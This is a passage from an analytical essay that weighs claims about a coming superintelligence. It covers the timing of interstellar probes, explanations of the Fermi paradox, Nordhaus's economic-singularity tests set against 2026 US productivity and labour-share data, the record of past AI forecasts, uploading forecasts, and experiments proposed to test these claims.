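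Kennedy's example was Barnard's Star, six light years away. A ship travelling at 150 kilometres per second, about nine times Voyager's speed, would take 12,000 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result: a wait of 635 years and a journey of 145 years, with growth of 1.4% a year. Those numbers fit a speed that doubles every century, or grows by about 0.7% a year. If the speed itself grew by 1.4% a year, the wait would be about 370 years, and the wait and journey together would take about 440.

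The growth rate of top speeds therefore matters most, and nobody knows what it will be. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, calculates that top speeds grew by 4.72% a year from a steam locomotive in 1804 to Voyager 1 in 2015. At that rate, waiting for a faster ship no longer means arriving sooner once the travel time has fallen to about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, that requires about 20% of light speed, which was Starshot's target. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and there is good reason to doubt it, because no spacecraft has left the solar system faster than Voyager 1, which launched almost fifty years ago.

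A sudden jump in AI could change the calculation in two ways. It could raise the growth rate. At 10% a year, for example, the best time to leave would be when the trip took about ten years. It could also make ships faster all at once. If a trip would take τ years now, waiting W years for a ship k times as fast gets travellers there sooner if W is less than τ(1 − 1/k). For a 70-year trip, that means waiting for an AI that will double the speed if it is due within 35 years, or for one that will increase the speed tenfold if it is due within 63. A Starshot probe would take only 21 years to reach Proxima Centauri, and even a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would take more than four, so no breakthrough within known physics could justify delaying the probe by more than about 17 years.

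Kennedy thought that a leap large enough to justify waiting was unlikely. When Centauri Dreams discussed his paper, a reader objected that the doubling time for technology was itself shrinking, and would be about two years by 2025 and a few weeks by 2030. Spacecraft speeds have not accelerated in this way. Kennedy answered that his method also works with accelerating growth, and that innovations are part of the overall growth rate and don't suddenly change it. A superintelligence could be the exception, but a planner would need some idea of when it would arrive to include it in the calculation.

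The calculation also covers only when to launch. Another reader pointed out that if everyone waited for faster computers, nobody would buy the present ones, and the faster ones would never arrive. The same goes for starships. Expecting a superintelligence may be a good reason not to launch a slow ship this century, but it is a much weaker reason to stop testing sails and lasers, since those tests help make later ships faster.

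A probe traveling at a fifth of light speed would reach Proxima Centauri after about 21 years, and its first signal from there would take a little over four more years to reach Earth. Even if a superintelligence had a probe ready in 2030, the year Hassabis once gave for the start of galactic colonization, people would not receive that signal until about 2055.

### Why there are no visible alien probes

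Musk's remark that SpaceX has never had to move a satellite to avoid an alien spacecraft is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the galaxy is old and vast but we see no sign of anyone else in it. Michael Hart set out the argument formally in 1975. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) explains that he allowed for a pause at each star while travellers founded a colony, and still found that earlier civilizations had had plenty of time to reach us. In 1980 Frank Tipler added probes that copy themselves, and concluded that intelligent aliens do not exist.

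Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that even slow ships could fill the galaxy in 50 million to one billion years. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, so it is puzzling that we see no sign of alien civilizations. Their own plan makes this more puzzling, because probes could also have come from other galaxies. With a two-billion-year head start and probes travelling at half the speed of light, civilizations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now.

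One explanation is that starflight is much harder than it looks, even for a superintelligence. That would count against the claim that a superintelligence would soon achieve it. Armstrong and Sandberg find this explanation unlikely, because the obstacle would have to stop every species, whatever technology it used, and they know of no theoretical reason for such an obstacle to exist. Several other explanations would not count against the claim.

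The simplest explanation is that no older civilization ever arose within reach, perhaps because life or intelligence is so rare. Sandberg later co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), which argued that scientists know so little about how often life begins that an empty galaxy should not surprise anyone.

Civilizations might also destroy themselves first. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that some researchers have suggested superintelligence is the "Great Filter", the step that almost no civilization gets past. *The Dark Planet* gives an objection, which it credits to Hassabis and others, that if AI replaced its makers, we should see the AI's own giant structures around other stars. This objection applies if the AI survives and expands, but not if it wrecks its civilization and then stops working.

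Perhaps aliens could travel between stars but don't want to. This would have to be true of nearly all of them. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) says that if even one civilization had decided to send out interstellar probes, they should have reached every star by now. Armstrong and Sandberg add that even a civilization with no wish to expand might send probes to stop its rivals from expanding.

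A newer explanation is that advanced AI expands quietly. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that a civilization's AI, if it could run a self-extending industry in space, would seek backups in case of disaster rather than conquest or prestige. In *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Tomaswick (2026) describes a probe that such an AI might send, which would weigh 10 kilograms, travel at 1% of light speed, and carry a store of knowledge and perhaps some biological material. The probe would need about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, less than Starshot's lasers would emit in a single launch. The AI would also limit how often its probes copied themselves, so that they didn't overrun the galaxy.

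Ivliev still expects such a civilization to leave some backups around other stars. He therefore places the filter before this stage, which would mean that few or no civilizations near us have reached it. But people could easily have missed a silent 10-kilogram object among the asteroids, so the absence of backups is much less certain than the absence of giant structures. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026) goes further and treats the whole paradox as a question about what people can detect.

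Seeing no sign of alien civilizations is evidence against interstellar travel only to the extent that such travel would have left visible signs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence could send self-copying probes to other stars. If it couldn't, we would certainly see no probes. If it could, but older civilizations are so rare or discreet that we would still have a 90% chance of seeing none, then seeing none lowers the 50% estimate only to 47%. If older civilizations are common and their probes hard to miss, so that the chance of seeing none is 20%, the estimate falls to 17%.

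The higher figure seems closer to the truth, because nobody knows how common civilizations are and a small probe would be almost impossible to find. There is also a selection effect, because people would probably never have evolved if alien machines had taken over the solar system a billion years ago. Anyone who can ask about aliens was therefore likely to see no sign of them. The lack of any sign is stronger evidence against the bolder idea that intelligent life is common and usually builds a superintelligence that soon remakes every star system it can reach.

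## What can be tested before a superintelligence exists

If machines were about to take over most human work, economic statistics should show it before anyone uploads a mind or launches a starship. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) worked out six signs of such a change and checked US data for each.

### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, growth keeps accelerating only if the elasticity of substitution, which Jones and Tonetti also used, is above 1. Here the elasticity measures how easily information technology can replace labour, energy and materials.

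Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed amount of labour, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, and technology that makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. He places the singularity at the point where growth passes 20% a year. In the simulation, the owners of capital receive about 80% of all income at that point.

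| Sign of an approaching singularity | Why it would be a sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capital easily replaces labour | A shortage of workers would no longer limit output | Ambiguous: the elasticity is close to 1 |
| 2. Productivity growth speeds up | This is what a singularity would mean for the economy | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| 3. Capital's share of income rises | Machines would be doing more of the work | Yes, slowly |
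| 4. Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Machines would be producing more machines | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| 5. Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of capital | Growth would come mainly from information technology | Yes, slowly |
| 6. Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | The second test could fail only because of bad measurement | No: industries that use information technology showed no broad surge |

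Two tests passed, but only weakly. Capital's share of income was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology's share of capital would take more than a century to reach its threshold. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In the version he published in 2021, he called this conclusion tentative but said the tests could give "early warning signs".

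These dates assume that the trends of a decade or so will continue for most of a century, an assumption that people who expect a singularity reject. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that economic forecasting gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century.

The first test could also miss a real singularity. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that would fail the test because machines cannot easily replace workers at any given moment. Its output still becomes infinite within a finite time, because the machines learn from data, which does not wear out as machinery does, and eventually they can do each task without people.

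### What the economy shows in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps Nordhaus's second, third and fifth tests up to date. It omits the first and sixth because they are hard to measure regularly, and the fourth because the ratio of capital to output could rise at first, as capital builds up before output does, then fall as each machine produces more. The lab adds other indicators, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12.

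In July 2026, two of the lab's 12 indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall. An indicator counts as at least mild evidence if it lands in the top 20% of outcomes that the lab simulates from earlier data, so chance alone should put two or three of the 12 there. Six landed there, but the indicators overlap, and the lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both strong results continue old trends: the rise in capital's share of income and the rise in software and research as a share of business assets. Growth in output and productivity, the measures closest to the meaning of "singularity", showed nothing unusual.

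Later productivity figures look similar. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported that output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. On 8 December the agency raised this to 2.4% in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Both are close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947 but well above the 1.5% a year of the 2007–2019 business cycle.

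Economists disagree about how much of this improvement comes from AI. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that companies have finished the costly early stage of adopting AI and begun to benefit. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the gains so far predate AI. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, described in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, found that underlying gains were close to zero without the effect of AI-related investment. Such investment, for example in building data centres, adds to output even if the AI makes no one more productive.

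The figures for pay look more dramatic. Between July and September, employees received 49.6% of US national income in wages and benefits. The share has not been below half in any full year since 1929, but it probably will be in 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Nordhaus's third test is for this kind of fall, but the fall began long before today's AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that labour's share on a separate official measure dropped from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in mid-2026.

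That is a drop of about 0.42 points a year. At that rate, labour's share would fall to 20%, leaving 80% for capital, in about 2104, so Nordhaus's date has hardly changed. However, the share fell by 0.9 points in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would reach 20% by about 2035. In the following quarter it fell by only 0.1 points, close to the earlier rate. The projected date depends heavily on which period the forecaster uses.

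These statistics can show whether machines are replacing labour across the economy. That is somewhat relevant to interstellar travel, because the most ambitious plans need robots to do the mining and building. It is much less relevant to uploading, which depends on a few laboratories too small to affect national income. The share of income paid to workers can also fall for reasons other than automation, such as companies gaining more power to set prices and wages.

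*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test that looks at AI directly. It compares AI's capability, *I*, with the speed at which that capability is improving. The key number, *p*, is roughly the percentage by which improvement speeds up when capability rises by 1%:

p = d log(dI/dt) / d log I

If a 10% rise in capability also raises the speed of improvement by 10%, *p* is 1 and growth is exponential. If it raises the speed by 21%, *p* is 2, and capability would become infinite in a finite time if nothing changed. Researchers would have to find a period in which *p* was above 1 and physical limits such as power and memory were not holding growth back to establish a singularity, or find that *p* was never above 1 to rule one out.

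The test is clearly defined, but its result depends on the scale used to score the AI, as with Thorstad's chess ratings. If an AI's score doubles every year, *p* is 1. The logarithm of the same AI's score rises by a fixed amount every year, so on that scale *p* is 0. Researchers would need to agree on a scale before looking at the data.

### How past forecasts scored

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the plan for sending probes to other galaxies, recruited volunteers to grade them. The graders of the 2009 list disagreed, and the harshest group judged 30% of the predictions true and 57% false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct, but in *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim to have been right more than half the time.

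Armstrong still thought 30% was much better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. A detailed prediction of how people will use computers in ten years can be wrong in many ways.

The 2019 predictions did worse. Armstrong split them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made about 3,000 judgements on a scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that they rated more than half of the predictions strongly wrong. One person who had graded the earlier list noticed that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, where he expected too much change.

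Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates were much like those of non-experts and earlier forecasters already proved wrong. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. If people give that answer in every decade, it is little evidence of when AI will arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined five famous predictions, including Kurzweil's, and found that experts were generally overconfident.

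Forecasters can also underestimate progress. Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, but the proof came in 2026. Such errors are a reason to take forecasts of very capable AI seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe forecasts of what such AI would make possible.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between predictions of when AI will arrive (timelines), predictions of what will follow if it does (scenarios), and claims that a particular method would work (plans). One of their examples of a plan is building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.

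The claim that a superintelligence would soon achieve uploading is a scenario about the physical world, where the record of such claims is less encouraging. Kurzweil's predictions were weaker on hardware and biology, and the feats AI has completed from the 2007 list are ones it could do on a computer. AlphaFold is a partial exception because it succeeded in biology, though with the help of protein structures that biologists had already measured.

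The roboticist Rodney Brooks has shown how a forecaster can make both kinds of claim easier to check. In 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, with dates running to 2050. He began grading them publicly every January with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019).

### Current forecasts of uploading

In October 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that someone would first emulate a full human brain in November 2073, with a range of 2042 to 2207. This forecast appeared alongside the main question on the Metaculus page *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016).

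Another question on the site, by will_aldred (2024), is closer to what proponents claim. It asks whether human mind uploading will have happened five years after AGI. In December 2024, 49 forecasters put the chance at 1.5%, with a range of 0.1% to 30%, according to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*. By November 2025, the estimate was 1%.

This is a conditional claim with a deadline, so events could prove the forecasters wrong. It fits Amodei's view that uploading is probably more than five years beyond powerful AI. But AGI is not superintelligence, and someone could accept the 1% and still expect uploading soon after a superintelligence arrives. The question is also due to close in January 2036, so the full five years can pass before then only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. All these forecasts were made before the proofs of 2026, and forecasters may have become more optimistic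 since.

Two small play-money prediction markets on Manifold give much higher chances. *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* gives a 10% chance of uploading before 2040 and requires a scan that captures at least 90% of a brain's synapses, neurons and supporting cells. *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer* gives a 42% chance before 2045 and requires a statement endorsed by at least ten people with doctorates.

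If both prices were right and the two rules were equivalent, a world without uploading at the start of 2040 would have a 36% chance of getting it in the next five years. Nothing about 2040 explains such a jump. A more likely explanation is that very few people have traded in either market, so one or two enthusiasts could move the price far.

### Four tests that could come sooner

Researchers can learn something about these claims before 2045. Proponents think what is mainly missing is ideas and designs, which AI can supply. Kelly thinks the speed of experiments will still limit progress. The four tests below illustrate how researchers could compare the two views, and their dates and designs are invented. Each side would have to write down beforehand how likely it thinks each result is, because a result both sides expected would change nobody's mind. Researchers would also need to record how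 much of the work AI did. If people passed a test without much help from AI, the result would show that the goal was closer than sceptics thought but would provide little evidence about what AI adds.

The first test is whether a simulated fly can learn as a real one does. Real flies that receive an electric shock along with a smell soon avoid the smell. A team could add update rules to the existing map of a fly's brain, fix those rules in advance, and train the simulated fly in the same way. Because programmers can easily write software that learns to avoid things, the simulation would also have to match real flies in experiments the team had not seen, for example in how quickly the memory fades when the smell comes without a shock.

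Proponents should expect this sooner than Kelly would, because the wiring map already exists and AI could search decades of published fly experiments for the rules. Kelly would expect the team to need new measurements of how a fly's connections change. If capable AI tried for several years and failed until somebody made those measurements, he would have been right about flies and probably about larger brains too. The failure would not show that the rules were impossible to find.

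A forecast that a mouse connectome will be complete by a stated year would test AI's skill at tracing neurons. Suppose imaging starts in January 2028 with 20 of the fastest electron microscopes and takes about four years. With present software, proofreading the map might take 900 people another four years. If AI did the proofreading in a month, the project would take a little over four years instead of eight. Even a superintelligence could not finish much sooner without more or faster microscopes.

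A proponent might therefore predict a finished map by the end of 2032, while someone who doubts the software might say 2036. Kelly could accept the earlier date, because tracing needs no new experiments once the images exist. If the map missed its deadline because the images were late, that would support Kelly's view that equipment sets the pace. If the images arrived on time but had not been traced, the miss would count against AI's ability. A miss caused by lack of money would show little about either view.

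The third test is the closest to uploading. Researchers could teach each of ten mice to turn left or right for food, choosing the direction by coin toss, and then preserve and scan their brains. A second team, which did not know which way each mouse had been taught to turn, would build an emulation of each mouse and put it in a virtual maze. If the emulations turned at random, the chance of all ten turning the way their mice were taught would be 1 in 1,024. The direction is chosen by coin toss because some mice already prefer one side, and the test is meant to detect something the mouse learned.

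To pass, the team would need good preservation, an accurate scan and a working model. It could then also test the update rules by reversing the reward and checking whether the emulations changed their habit as quickly as living mice do. Proponents would expect a team to pass soon after the first mouse connectomes, while Kelly would expect a long delay during which researchers experimented on living neurons.

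If the emulations could not walk, we would learn nothing from the test about memory. But if they explored the maze like normal mice and turned at random, the scan or the model must have missed whatever stored the habit. A run of such failures with better and better scans would be serious evidence against this route to uploading, including for people whose brains were already in storage, though another method might still work.

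Engineers could test laser propulsion for starflight by pushing a small sail in space. A 100-kilowatt beam would push a perfectly reflecting one-gram sail with a force of about 0.0007 newtons, enough to add 400 metres per second to its speed in ten minutes. If the sail had an area of one square metre, the beam would push it about 70 times as hard as sunlight does, so engineers could easily tell the two effects apart. The sail would have to stay in the beam without steering and survive the heat, both of which Starshot's researchers still need to demonstrate.

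Proponents should expect a successful flight sooner, because AI could design the patterns that keep the sail centred and simulate thousands of versions. Kelly would expect the first real sails to behave in ways the simulations had not predicted. If sails that worked in simulation kept tumbling or burning in orbit, that would support his view. A successful flight would still be a small step, because Starshot's probe would have to travel 150,000 times as fast. A success also would not show that anyone could afford the full laser array. If no sail flew, the most likely reason would be that nobody had paid for the launch.
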